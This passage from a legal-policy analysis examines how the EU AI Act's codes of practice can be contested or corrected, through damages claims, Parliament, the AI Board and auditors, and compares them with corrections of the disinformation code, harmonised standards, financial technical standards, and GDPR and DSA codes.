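Critics who find a code too weak cannot start a case of this kind, but they may be able to join one. If a signatory contested a fine by arguing that it had followed the code, an organisation of authors or consumers could ask to intervene on the Commission's side. It would have to show an interest in the result, and the General Court tends to accept associations if the ruling would affect their members. An intervener can support the Commission's case and add arguments, but it cannot bring its own claims.

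No such case is in sight, since the Commission's known uses of its powers over general-purpose models have so far been requests for information.

### Claiming damages

Article 340 of the Treaty obliges the EU to compensate for damage caused by its institutions. A claimant has five years to sue, so a claim for harm caused by the August 2025 assessment could be brought until at least August 2030. The claimant does not need to have the assessment annulled first.

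The Commission is liable for damages only if it committed a sufficiently serious breach of a rule meant to give rights to individuals, and that breach directly caused the loss. These conditions are hard to meet. In the leading case, *Bergaderm* (C-352/98 P), a French maker of sun oil went into liquidation after the Commission restricted an ingredient because of a suspected cancer risk. The company sued for damages and lost in 2000 because it could not show a sufficiently serious breach.

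A rightsholder would struggle with every condition. Article 56 gives the Commission considerable discretion, and the article's rules on assessing codes are hard to read as giving rights to authors. The loss would also come mainly from a developer's decision to copy the work, so suing the developer is a more direct way to recover the loss.

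## What Parliament, member states and auditors can do

Parliament and the member states can take up any objection to a code, whereas a court can only hear a complaint that someone has broken the law. They can consider the rightsholders' view that the copyright chapter is a bad bargain, for example, and they have no two-month deadline to meet. But they cannot amend a code or reverse the Commission's assessment of it, and they usually obtain only an explanation.

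### Questions, hearings and the working group

Parliament has 720 members, and its powers over the Commission need very different levels of support:

| Step | Support needed | What Parliament can obtain |
|---|---|---|
| Written question | One member | A published answer, normally within six weeks |
| Own-initiative resolution | A majority of the votes cast | A public position, to which the Commission normally responds |
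| Request for a new law | 361 members | A proposal, or the Commission's reasons for not making one |
| Committee of inquiry | A request by 180 members, then a vote | Evidence and a report on alleged breaches of EU law or maladministration |
| Motion of censure | Two-thirds of the votes cast, including at least 361 members | The resignation of the whole Commission |

An outsider needs to persuade only one member of Parliament to submit a written question. The Commission has to answer, and Parliament publishes the exchange. This is much faster than an Ombudsman inquiry, but nobody checks the quality of the answer, so the wording of the question matters. If a member asks whether the GPAI code is adequate, the Commission will say yes. It would be more useful to ask when the Commission last monitored the code under Article 56(6), what it found, and what it has done about a particular passage under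 Article 56(8).

Members can also question officials and drafters in person, mainly through Parliament's working group on the AI Act. On 4 February 2026 the experts drafting the content-labelling code presented their progress to the group, according to the European Parliament. Lucilla Sioli, director of the AI Office, discussed the proposed amendments to the Act at the same meeting. During the drafting of the GPAI code, a co-chair of the group reported to committee five times between January and May 2025. Recordings of these reports are online, so a critic can check what the co-chair passed on.

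Parliament has had less success getting access to the AI Board. In March 2025 the secretariats of its committees on the internal market and civil liberties asked to attend Board meetings as observers. The Board decided to "further analyse the request", according to the minutes (European Commission, *AI Board meeting*, 2025). The Board has since admitted Moldova as an observer, but there is no sign that it has admitted Parliament.

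### What members of Parliament have achieved

The final GPAI code largely met the clearest demand MEPs made during its drafting, that providers should have to assess risks to fundamental rights. But civil society groups had asked for the same thing, so it is impossible to say how much the letter from Benifei and other negotiators of the Act contributed.

The working group's co-chairs endorsed the final text in July 2025, before the Commission had assessed it (Digital Policy Alert, *European Parliament AI Act working group co-chairs endorsed general-purpose AI code*). Their support must have made a positive assessment easier to defend. The members who knew the code best had already welcomed it when Sergey Lagodinsky raised the energy exemption at the end of that month.

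Members also had some influence on the content-labelling code. The second draft incorporated contributions from them and from the member states, according to the European Commission's *Seventh AI Board meeting*, though the Commission did not say which passages changed as a result.

Resolutions have achieved less. In March 2026 Parliament adopted one on copyright and generative AI, calling for much more transparency about the works used in training and for fair payment to rightsholders. Such a resolution does not bind the Commission, which can reply that it is studying the matter or that existing law is enough.

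Parliament had a stronger tool that spring than its resolution in favour of rightsholders, because it was negotiating the amendments to the AI Act with the Council. Legislators can add provisions to a bill that the Commission did not propose. Spain, for example, wanted the bill to ban AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent. The Council of the EU's *MS comments on the second Presidency compromise text* (2026) records Finland's objection that new prohibitions would delay the bill. The ban was still included, and Parliament approved the package in June, according to the European Parliament's press release *AI Act* (2026). But the legislators did not change Article 53, the provision rightsholders had complained about, which contains the duties on copyright and training summaries.

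Parliament is still asking for more control. On 12 November 2026 it voted by 405 to 133, with 60 abstentions, for closer parliamentary scrutiny of AI in democratic processes and public administration, according to The Brussels Times' *MEPs push for stricter AI oversight in European democracy and governance* (2026). That resolution does not bind the Commission either.

Parliament can also support a complainant whom the Commission has ignored, but usually long after the event. For example, the Ombudsman recommended wider access to documents about a proposed law on child sexual abuse, and the Commission refused to grant it. In February 2026, the European Parliament's Committee on Petitions published its *Report on the annual report on the activities of the European Ombudsman*, which covers the Ombudsman's work in 2024. In it, the committee proposed that Parliament say it "regrets" the refusal.

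### The budget and a motion of censure

Parliament and the Council decide the EU's budget together, so Parliament can press for more money for the AI Office or try to hold some back until the Commission meets a condition. Holding money back would be an odd way to correct a weak code, since the AI Office both organises the codes and enforces the Act.

Parliament also votes each year on whether to approve how the Commission spent the budget, a procedure called discharge. This better suits the complaint about the consultancies that supported the drafting, because the complaint concerns a contract paid for with EU money. Parliament normally votes on a year's spending in the spring two years later, so spending in 2025 should come up in spring 2027. Members could ask whether the Commission checked the consultancies' ties to AI companies before hiring them. The Commission has to act on Parliament's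 observations, but Parliament cannot cancel the contract or undo the drafting.

A motion of censure is far out of proportion to a dispute over a code. Parliament cannot dismiss an individual commissioner on its own. Censure would remove the whole Commission, including the members responsible for farming and trade, and the next Commission would inherit the same code. A motion is also very hard to pass. In July 2025, one prompted largely by President Ursula von der Leyen's text messages with the head of Pfizer received 175 votes, less than half the minimum of 361.

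### What the AI Board did on the two codes

Member states act mainly through the AI Board. The copyright co-chair describes the Board's role in drafting the GPAI code as mostly advisory, or even that of an observer, and the records support this. The chairs of the drafting groups reported on their progress at the Board's second meeting in December 2024, according to the European Commission's *Second meeting AI Board*.

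At the third meeting, on 24 March 2025, members welcomed the recent changes in the third draft. Civil society groups and Benifei were attacking this draft over fundamental rights, but the minutes record no objection on that point. Several members asked for more consultation of member states and more time to comment. The AI Office arranged an online briefing on the draft for 3 April.

The minutes do not show which governments said what. At the same meeting, members agreed that anyone who wanted their position recorded would have to say so when speaking. Voters and national parliaments therefore have to ask their ministry what its representative said about a code. The ministry can ask its representative to have any objection recorded next time.

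The Board was better prepared for the content-labelling code. Representatives of all 27 member states took part in the work, according to the University of Pisa's *EU AI Office Names Dino Pedreschi Vice-Chair of Working Group 1*. In March 2026, Board members questioned the drafters about the second draft. Digital Watch's *EU AI Board reviews AI Act implementation and tech sovereignty agenda* reports that they reviewed the final version on 11 June, the day after publication.

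The Board does not seem to have held a full meeting to decide whether either code was adequate. The European Commission lists no Board meeting between 30 June and 24 October 2025, although the Board published its assessment of the GPAI code on 1 August. It also lists none between 11 June and 17 September 2026, although the assessment of the labelling code came out on 9 July. The members presumably agreed in writing or left the work to a smaller group. That is normal practice for officials, but it leaves outsiders without minutes that might show whether any government objected.

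Governments have more direct power over labelling, because their national authorities judge many non-signatories' own measures case by case, according to the European Commission. A strict authority can therefore ask more of a non-signatory than a lenient authority can, as long as the demand has a basis in Article 50.

### What "utmost account" requires

The Commission must now take "utmost account" of the Board's opinion, but it does not have to follow it. The 2011 Regulation on implementing acts uses the same phrase for the advisory procedure, in which the Commission may adopt a measure even after the committee of member states has given a negative opinion.

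The Court of Justice explained what taking "utmost account" of a Commission recommendation requires of national telecoms regulators in *Koninklijke KPN* (C-28/15), decided in 2016. The recommendation concerned the prices that phone companies charge each other for connecting calls. The Court held that a regulator should in principle follow the recommendation, but could depart from it if the regulator thought the recommended method unsuitable in the circumstances and gave reasons.

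It is less certain that the Commission must give reasons for departing from the Board's opinion on a code. Telecoms law expressly required the regulators to explain themselves, but Article 56(6) does not mention reasons. The European Parliament and Council did include such a duty in the amended Article 75, under which the AI Office must take utmost account of a national authority's request to investigate an AI system and, if it decides not to act, tell the authority why. A lawyer for the Commission could argue that they left this duty out of Article 56(6) on purpose.

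The Commission probably has to give reasons if it rejects the Board's opinion. Without them, it would be hard to tell whether the Commission had taken any account of the opinion, let alone the utmost account. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights also obliges the administration to give reasons for its decisions, and the Commission must publish its assessment in any case. Saying that it had "considered" the Board's view would probably not be enough. The Commission should say which objections it rejected and why.

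The AI Board cannot make the Commission accept its view of a code and could only publish its disagreement. National regulators have a stronger position under data protection law. A national authority must take utmost account of the European Data Protection Board's opinion on certain draft decisions, and if it refuses to follow the opinion, that board can issue a binding decision. If the AI Board published its disagreement, a government might then sue, provided the assessment of the code has binding effects, and anyone else could complain to the Ombudsman about missing reasons.

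Under Article 66, the Board can issue opinions on its own initiative, including on how codes of practice are working, without waiting for a new code. If several governments thought the GPAI code too weak on copyright, they could propose an opinion now, and the Commission would find it difficult to ignore when it next assessed the code. Proposing such an opinion is probably the most useful thing a critic can ask of a national ministry.

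### The scientific panel and the advisory forum

The AI Act created two more bodies that could comment on codes. The Commission chooses the independent experts on the scientific panel, who advise the AI Office on general-purpose models. The advisory forum represents industry, small companies, civil society and academia, and includes the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency as a permanent member.

Neither the panel nor the forum was working when the Commission and the Board assessed the GPAI code in August 2025. In March 2025 the AI Office was still preparing the call for panel members and planning the forum. *AI related EU Policy Initiatives* (2026), a set of slides from February 2026 published by the Cypriot standards organisation CYS, still listed establishing both bodies among its priorities. According to Digital Watch, both had members by June 2026, a month before the labelling code was assessed,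 but there is no sign that either gave a view on it.

Members of the advisory forum have limited power over codes. The forum may give opinions only when the Board or the Commission asks for them, so a rightsholders' group with a seat could not get it to issue an opinion on the copyright chapter unprompted. But the forum publishes an annual report on its activities, where members might record their concerns.

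If the scientific panel suspects that a model poses a specific risk at EU level, it can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" on its own initiative, and the Office may then investigate. An alert concerns a model rather than a code, but if the provider had followed the code's safety and security chapter in full, the alert would be good evidence, from experts the Commission itself chose, that the chapter had missed something.

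### Audits and the evaluation due in 2028

The European Court of Auditors checks whether EU bodies spend money lawfully and get good results for it. It chooses its own subjects. In 2024 it published a critical report on the EU's support for investment in AI. It could examine the contract with the consultancies, or whether the AI Office has enough skilled staff, but it could not rule that a code falls short of Article 55. The Commission publishes a reply to each recommendation and may reject it. An audit usually takes more than a year, so it is little help to someone who wants a passage changed soon.

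Article 112 of the AI Act, which the 2026 amendment left unchanged, also requires the Commission to evaluate the AI Office and report to Parliament and the Council by 2 August 2028 on how it functions and whether it needs more powers or resources. By the same date, the Commission must report on progress with standards for energy-efficient general-purpose models and consider whether binding measures are necessary, which may interest people who share Lagodinsky's concerns.

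Article 112 has two weaknesses as a check on codes of practice. The Commission will be evaluating part of itself. The article also doesn't require a separate evaluation of these codes, although it requires one for the voluntary codes of conduct, which concern AI systems that are not high-risk. Parliament could ask the Commission to cover codes of practice anyway, since the Commission already has to monitor them under Article 56(6).

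In 2026 the legislators added a duty in Article 64(3) to give the AI Office "adequate resources". They set no staff number and made the duty subject to the normal budget negotiations. The duty also covers only enforcement of the Act, so it does not clearly help the officials who organise the drafting and revision of codes. Members of Parliament can still cite it when they negotiate the budget, and the accompanying recital supports a request for permanent staff with technical expertise.

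### Whether the Commission's accountability to Parliament is enough

One can reasonably argue that codes need no further political control. Parliament elects the Commission's president and can dismiss the whole Commission, and its working group followed the drafting of both codes. The codes are voluntary, and Parliament and the Council still set the duties. Few people would want politicians to vote on how a company should test a model for dangerous capabilities.

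But holding the Commission accountable for its work as a whole does little to correct a mistake in one document. A member who gets an evasive answer about the energy exemption can ask again, but the Commission can give the same answer. Both institutions know that Parliament will not bring down the Commission over the exemption. Parliament can also change the law, but normally only after the Commission proposes a bill.

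MEPs and national governments can do more than critics recognise while a code is being drafted, because its drafters are still looking for a text that everyone will accept. The critics are mostly right that after an assessment, political controls come too late and bind nobody. The first update of the GPAI code is due by summer 2027, a year before the Commission has to report on the AI Office. Anyone who wants a stronger chapter would therefore do best to approach the working group and a national ministry in the first months of 2027, before a new draft has settled.

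## How the EU has corrected other codes, standards and guidance

Nobody has yet corrected either AI code, so the best evidence on how a correction might go comes from other documents that help people apply EU law or policy. Online platforms, private standards bodies, financial supervisors and trade associations all write such documents, and the EU has had to deal with mistakes in them. The procedures differ most in who can start a correction. A member state can make the Commission decide whether one clause of a technical standard is good enough, but nobody can make it do the same for an AI code.

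### The Code of Practice on Disinformation

At the Commission's invitation, large online platforms and advertising associations agreed on a code against disinformation in September 2018. Facebook, Google, Twitter and Mozilla signed it that October, and Microsoft and TikTok joined later. The code contained 15 commitments, such as keeping advertising money away from websites that spread falsehoods and giving researchers access to data. Each company chose which ones to accept.

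A panel of media organisations, academics and civil society groups, which had advised on the draft, immediately complained that the code had no measurable objectives and no means of enforcement. The Commission first let the code run for a year without insisting on changes, and collected evidence from the companies' own reports, a consultancy and ERGA, the group of national media regulators.

In September 2020, European Commission staff published the *Assessment of the Code of Practice on Disinformation*. They gave the code some credit because platforms had labelled political advertising in the EU for the first time and built searchable libraries of it. Google alone had labelled more than 185,000 election adverts before and after the European elections of 2019.

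Most of the document is about faults, and it is far more specific than the published accounts of the Commission's opinion on the GPAI code. The platforms had promised to develop a definition of "issue-based advertising", but only Facebook had done so. When Facebook users shared a political advert, the label showing who had paid for it disappeared. Companies reported figures for the whole EU or the world, so national regulators could not tell what had happened in their countries. Researchers' access to data was "episodic and arbitrary".

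Some problems lay in the code's design. WhatsApp and Messenger were outside it, and no advertiser had joined individually. Users had no guaranteed way to complain if a platform wrongly removed their posts. The signatories had promised to hire an outside organisation to review their reports, but never managed to. The only penalty for breaking the code was expulsion, which the other signatories would have had to impose on a competitor. In its press release *Disinformation* (2020), the European Commission attributed the shortcomings mainly to self-regulation.

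The Commission could not rewrite this code either. On 26 May 2021 it published guidance on what a stronger version should contain, and the signatories started drafting again, this time with fact-checkers, civil society groups and smaller companies. The new code came out on 16 June 2022, 21 months after the assessment. It had 34 signatories, 44 commitments and 128 detailed measures.

The rewrite dealt with most of the faults on paper:

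| Fault found in 2020 | What the 2022 code contains |
|---|---|
| Vague terms and a narrow list of manipulative practices | A wider definition of disinformation and a shared list of practices, including deep fakes and hacked material |
| No usable performance indicators | Indicators for each service, many of them by country, and reports every six months from the largest platforms |
| Little access to data for researchers | Commitments to provide data, partly through an independent body |
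| No way for users to complain | A commitment to tell users about action against their content and let them appeal |
| Weak monitoring | A permanent task force chaired by the Commission and a public website for the reports |
| Companies choose their own commitments | The same choice, although they must explain why a commitment does not apply to them |

The last fault proved the most serious. Twitter, by then under new ownership, left the code in May 2023, three months before the Digital Services Act (DSA) began to apply to it. The remaining platforms kept reporting, but the European Digital Media Observatory found in a 2025 evaluation that their reports often described measures without showing whether they worked. The 2020 assessment had identified much the same problem.

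Companies also reduced their promises when the code was about to gain more legal weight. On 13 February 2025 the Commission and the European Board for Digital Services, which brings together the national regulators, recognised it as a code of conduct under the DSA, with effect from 1 July. From then on, the largest platforms' yearly independent audits covered compliance with their commitments. Just before the recognition, signatories submitted new lists of the commitments they accepted. Democracy Reporting International, a Berlin research group, found that the largest platforms and search engines had dropped 31% of the measures they had accepted in 2022. Google told the Commission that it would not build fact-checks into its search results or YouTube.

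Binding law now covers some of the same matters as the code. The DSA requires the largest platforms to keep a proper library of adverts and to give researchers access to data, two areas that the Commission's staff had found inadequate in 2020. In December 2025 the Commission fined X, formerly Twitter, €120 million under the DSA, partly for failing to meet these two requirements. X had left the code two and a half years earlier but was still bound by the DSA.

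This history supports critics of the AI codes who want the Commission to publish a frank list of faults. Such a list gave the drafters of 2022 specific faults to work through, and the Commission needed no special power to write it. But the list alone probably did not persuade the companies. During the rewrite, the EU was negotiating the DSA, with fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover, and a better code could help a company show it was dealing with the risks. The AI Act's duties already apply, so signatories of the GPAI code have less reason to fear the next law.

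The dropped commitments also point to a risk in the first update of the GPAI code, because a stricter code with fewer signatories might achieve less than the current one.

### Objections to harmonised standards

Harmonised standards have a more formal correction procedure. A standard creates a presumption of conformity only while its reference is published in the Official Journal, so the Commission can remove that presumption by withdrawing the reference. This leaves the text unchanged, as it belongs to the private body that wrote it.

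Article 11 of Regulation 1025/2012 lets member states and Parliament formally object to a harmonised standard. They must explain in detail which requirement the standard fails to meet. The Commission must then consult a committee or other experts and decide whether to publish the standard's reference in the Official Journal, refuse to publish it or publish it with a restriction. If the reference is already published, the Commission can keep, restrict or withdraw it, but it must use the examination procedure, which common rules would also require. The Commission must also inform the standards body and, if necessary, ask it to revise the standard.

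#### One clause on visibility

EN 474-1, a standard for diggers and other earth-moving machines, shows how a restriction works. Drivers of these machines often cannot see people standing close by. After fatal accidents in Germany, one person petitioned the European Parliament twice, arguing that poor visibility from the driver's seat had caused the accidents. The machines involved followed the standard.

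The Commission could take up the complaint itself, and did, because the Machinery Directive had its own objection procedure, in Article 10, which the Commission as well as member states could start. According to *Earthmoving machinery* (2014), an article from KAN, the German body that represents occupational safety interests in standardisation, a majority in both responsible committees supported the objection. The fault was in ISO 5006, an international standard that EN 474-1 referred to for its visibility requirements.

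In *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2015/27* (2015), the European Commission concluded that machines built to the standard did not give drivers enough visibility to work without risk to themselves or others. It kept the reference in the Official Journal but added a warning about clause 5.8.1, on the operator's field of view. Following that clause no longer created a presumption that a machine met two of the Directive's requirements, on seeing danger zones when starting and on visibility while driving.

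The rest of the standard kept its effect, as CECE (2016), the European association of construction equipment makers, told its members' customers and regulators. Manufacturers could still sell their machines, but they now had to document how they had assessed and addressed the visibility risks instead of relying on the standard.

The restriction came fairly quickly. According to CECE (2017), the Commission notified the objection on 27 March 2014 and published the warning a little over nine months later, on 8 January 2015. It took effect on 28 January.

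Correcting the text took much longer. In early 2014 national market surveillance authorities had listed five improvements to ISO 5006. One was to lower the object used in close-range visibility tests from 1.5 metres to 1 metre, so that drivers could see smaller obstacles near the machine. KAN thought the dispute over the presumption had sped up the work and expected the revised standard by the end of 2015, but ISO did not publish it until 2017.

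The Commission also attached a restriction to the 2018 version of EN 474-1, as the amended form of its *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2019/436* (2019) shows, and later to the 2019 version. It then had to correct its own mistake by restoring the 2018 version for a limited period, because it had replaced that version without giving manufacturers time to adapt, according to a later decision on EUR-Lex. More than six years after the first warning, manufacturers still could not rely on the whole standard.

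A partial restriction can therefore protect people before the drafters agree on a better text, but it does not guarantee that they will do so soon. Even a small amendment can be slow. CECE (2025) complained that changing a single clause of the EN 474 series now triggers a full assessment of the standard, and asked for a quicker way to correct particular clauses. Manufacturers have an interest in lighter checks, but the complaint also comes from people who have to revise the standard.

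#### How often governments object

Formal objections are rare. The European Commission's public list, *Notification system*, includes 43 from June 2013 to December 2025, on products including toys, condoms, lifejackets and lawnmowers. Ten, all about construction products, appeared on the same day in December 2015. The list gives no outcomes and leaves out EN 474-1, so it is a poor guide to how often objections succeed.

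Some objections fail. In January 2017 the Commission rejected Germany's objections to the standards for wood flooring and indoor sports surfaces, about 13 months after it had put those standards on the list, and the EU courts upheld its decisions. A standard can also face more than one objection, as the one for aggregates in concrete did in 2015 and again in April 2025.

A 2025 evaluation of the EU's standardisation rules found the objection process lengthy, complex and inefficient, according to the Product Compliance Institute's *Results of the evaluation of the EU standardization strategy* (2025). The Commission proposed new rules in October 2026, mainly to cut the average time for writing a standard from six years to four, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026). The proposal would repeal Regulation 1025/2012,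 as the title of a Swedish consultation shows, Regeringskansliet's *Remiss av Förslag till Europaparlamentets och rådets förordning om europeisk standardisering* (2026). Governments that value the right to object will have to check that the new law keeps it.

Member states and Parliament may eventually need to use their power to object to harmonised standards on AI. If such a standard replaces the GPAI code under the present rules, either could object to a single clause of it, which neither can do while the same requirement is in the code.

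### Correcting the financial supervisors

The EU has three supervisory authorities for finance, which cover banking, insurance and pensions, and securities markets. They are agencies with their own legal personality, separate from the Commission. EU financial laws often give them the task of drafting technical standards, which set out the details of a duty. These drafts become binding only when the Commission adopts them.

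The Commission has three months to adopt a draft in full, in part or with amendments, or to reject it. If it does not want to adopt the draft in full, it must send it back with reasons, and the supervisors have six weeks to revise it and reply in a formal opinion. The Commission may then make the changes itself, but it may not alter the content without first coordinating with the supervisors. For the standards that supplement a law, Parliament or the Council can still object after adoption.

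A dispute about IT suppliers in finance resembles the complaint that the GPAI code goes beyond what the AI Act requires. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires banks, insurers and other financial companies to control the risks from their technology suppliers. In July 2024 the three European Supervisory Authorities sent the Commission a draft standard on suppliers' use of subcontractors. Article 5 of the draft would have required financial companies to monitor the whole chain of subcontractors behind an important service.

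On 21 January 2025 the Commission rejected the draft standard because Article 5 went beyond what DORA had asked the authorities to specify. It did not dispute the rest. The authorities replied on 7 March that they had no further changes to propose, and on 24 March the Commission adopted the standard without Article 5. The Commission had taken almost six months to object, twice the time allowed, and the correction then took about two months.

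The authorities do not always agree with the Commission's changes. In September 2024 the Commission rejected another of their drafts under DORA, on the registers that financial companies must keep of their IT contracts. The draft accepted only one type of code for identifying suppliers, and the Commission wanted to let companies use a second, free one. The authorities warned that this would make the registers more complicated and more expensive to run. That November, the Commission adopted the standard with both codes allowed.

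If the Commission had the same power over the GPAI code, it could have removed the exemption on energy consumption and kept everything else. But technical standards are binding Commission acts, so the Commission has to be able to control what they contain, whereas companies sign a code as it stands. The closest equivalent to these standards in the AI Act is a set of common rules, whose wording the Commission would also control.

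#### The right to send reasoned advice

The supervisors also publish guidelines and answers to questions about financial law, without needing the Commission's approval. Banks complained for years that some of these added duties that were not in the law. In response, the legislators added Article 60a to the regulations governing all three supervisors, with effect from January 2020. It lets any person or company send the Commission "reasoned advice" that a supervisor has exceeded its powers through guidelines or answers, including by asking for something disproportionate.

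The right applies only to matters of "direct and individual concern" to the sender, the same words as in the strict test for suing in the EU courts. Guidelines usually apply to a whole industry, so very few banks could show that a guideline concerned them individually. Article 60a does not require the Commission to reply, sets no deadline and does not let the Commission amend the guidelines.

There seems to be no publicly known case of anyone using Article 60a. That may be because its test is so strict, or because banks prefer to raise such problems informally. The French banking federation's case about product guidelines began before Article 60a existed and reached the Court of Justice through a national court.

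People who object to an AI code would gain little from a provision copied from Article 60a. They can already write to the Commission without showing individual concern, and it is free to ignore them. A useful provision would also need a duty to answer within a fixed time, which Article 60a lacks.

### Codes under the GDPR and the Digital Services Act

The GDPR lets trade associations write codes of conduct on how their members handle personal data. *The AI Act's GPAI Code* calls these perhaps the closest precedent for the AI codes, because both link voluntary commitments to official supervision. But independent national data protection authorities enforce the GDPR, while the Commission enforces the AI Act's duties on general-purpose models.

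An association submits its draft to one of these authorities, which approves the draft only if it complies with the GDPR and protects people well enough. If the code covers activities in several countries, the authority must first consult the European Data Protection Board, in which all the national authorities sit. Changes to an approved code go through the same procedure, so an association can submit an amendment to one part and get a decision on it. Outsiders cannot submit amendments.

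The GDPR also separates the people who write a code from those who check compliance with it. For private companies, a monitoring body must handle complaints and can suspend or exclude a member that breaks the code. A national authority accredits this body and can withdraw the accreditation. The GPAI code has no independent monitor, since the AI Office both supervises the signatories and chairs their task force.

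In September 2015, data protection authorities declined to approve a code for cloud computing and listed its shortcomings. An industry group convened by the Commission had written the code under the privacy law that preceded the GDPR. The Belgian authority approved a reworked version, the EU Cloud Code of Conduct, in May 2021. The refusal was not the only reason for the delay, because the GDPR replaced the old law in the meantime and the code had to be adapted to it.

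That order helps people who find a code too weak, because drafters who still need the authority's approval have a reason to improve their draft. Signatories of the GPAI code already have the Commission's positive assessment, so they can put off changes.

Article 45 of the DSA requires the Commission and the European Board for Digital Services to assess whether a code of conduct meets its aims, monitor it, publish their conclusions and encourage its regular review. The AI Act contains nearly the same duties, probably borrowed from this article. Unlike the AI Act, the DSA also allows the Commission and the Board to invite signatories to take the necessary action if they systematically fail to comply with a code.

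This call for action is an invitation, so a company can decline it, although the Commission may consider a very large platform's unexplained refusal to join a code when judging whether the platform has broken the DSA. The call also concerns companies that break their promises, and does not help if the promises are too weak. An equivalent in the AI Act would have done nothing about the energy exemption, because a provider that uses the exemption is following the code.

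The Commission chairs the DSA's Board but not the AI Board, so on this point the AI Act gives governments slightly more independence.

### Whether the AI Act lacks a partial correction

Unlike other EU laws, the AI Act does not seem to provide for approving a text with restrictions or changes. The law on standards expressly allows a restriction, the financial regulations let the Commission adopt a draft "in part", and the GDPR provides for amendments. Article 56 of the AI Act mentions only the adequacy of a code and its "review and adaptation". The legislators rewrote the paragraph on adequacy in 2026 but did not add a power to approve a code with an exception. A lawyer for the Commission could argue that if they had wanted such a power, they would have used the wording found in the other laws.

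The DSA weakens that argument because it does not expressly provide for partial correction either, so the AI Act is not unusual among the laws that provide for codes. Article 56 also does not rule out finding a code adequate in all but one respect, such as the energy exemption. The Commission would only be stating the limits of its own assessment, much as it did for clause 5.8.1 of the standard on diggers.

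Manufacturers had designed their machines to the whole of EN 474-1, and they could still use the rest of the standard after the restriction. Providers who might object that they signed up to a complete code would be in the same position. A presumption of conformity is also worth more to a company than the effect of a code. If the Commission can take away part of that presumption, there seems to be little reason why it could not limit a code's effect, provided it explains its reasons and gives companies time to adapt. An express rule would still be better, because it would settle the point before a provider went to court over it.

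Defenders of the AI Act argue that the Commission or another authority needs a formal power to correct standards bodies, financial supervisors and trade associations because these are separate from the Commission. They say the AI Office is part of the Commission, which can tell its own staff to do better.

This is convincing for documents that the Office writes itself, such as the template for training summaries, but not for the GPAI code. The Commission maintains that independent experts wrote the code and that it cannot amend it. If so, those experts are outsiders in the same sense as a standards committee, and the case for a formal procedure is just as strong. If the code is really the Commission's own work, the Commission should be able to correct it without a formal procedure, but it cannot then also describe the code as the work of independent experts.

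The reply also overlooks the value of separation. The Commission convened the drafters of the disinformation code but was less closely involved in choosing and advising them than it was with the chairs of the GPAI code, and its staff criticised the disinformation code at length. The staff's task was easier in one respect, because they could look back on a year of practice, while the Commission assessed the GPAI code before the duties applied. The difference in tone therefore does not prove that the Commission went easy on a text it had helped to produce. A critical report on the GPAI code's first years would be good evidence that the Commission can judge such a text fairly.

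The bigger gap in the AI Act is that no one has a right to a decision on an objection to a code. Once a member state or Parliament objects to a standard, the Commission must decide, and a member state that disagrees with the decision can challenge it in court. For an AI code, a member state can only ask for a decision. The legislators could close this gap with one sentence in Article 56 that lets a member state, the AI Board or Parliament object to part of a code and requires the Commission to publish a reasoned decision within, say, six months. They would not need to give anyone the power to rewrite what companies have signed.

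| Text | Who can start a correction | Can part of it be corrected? | A real case | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disinformation code, before the DSA recognised it | The Commission, by publishing criticism, and the signatories | Yes, if the signatories agree | 21 months from assessment to new code | A complete rewrite with more precise commitments; later, platforms dropped some |
| Harmonised standards | A member state or Parliament; under the Machinery Directive, also the Commission | Yes, by restricting the legal effect of a clause | EN 474-1: about nine months to the warning, three years to the revised ISO standard | Manufacturers had to prove good visibility in another way |
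| Financial technical standards | The Commission, before adoption | Yes, expressly | DORA subcontracting: two months from objection to adoption | One article removed |
| Financial supervisors' guidelines | The supervisor; people directly and individually concerned may send the Commission advice | Yes, by the supervisor | No publicly known use of Article 60a | – |
| GDPR codes | The association that owns the code | Yes, by an approved amendment | Cloud code: more than five and a half years from refusal to approval | A reworked code under a new law |
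| DSA codes | The Commission and the Board can encourage a review or call on signatories to act | Yes, by a review; no express partial assessment | Disinformation code: recognised three years after the rewrite | Yearly audits of the largest platforms' commitments |
| AI codes | The AI Office can encourage a review; the Commission can reassess; others can only ask | Yes, by a review; no express partial assessment | Energy exemption: more than 14 months from the first letter to the end of the Ombudsman's inquiry | Nothing in the code |
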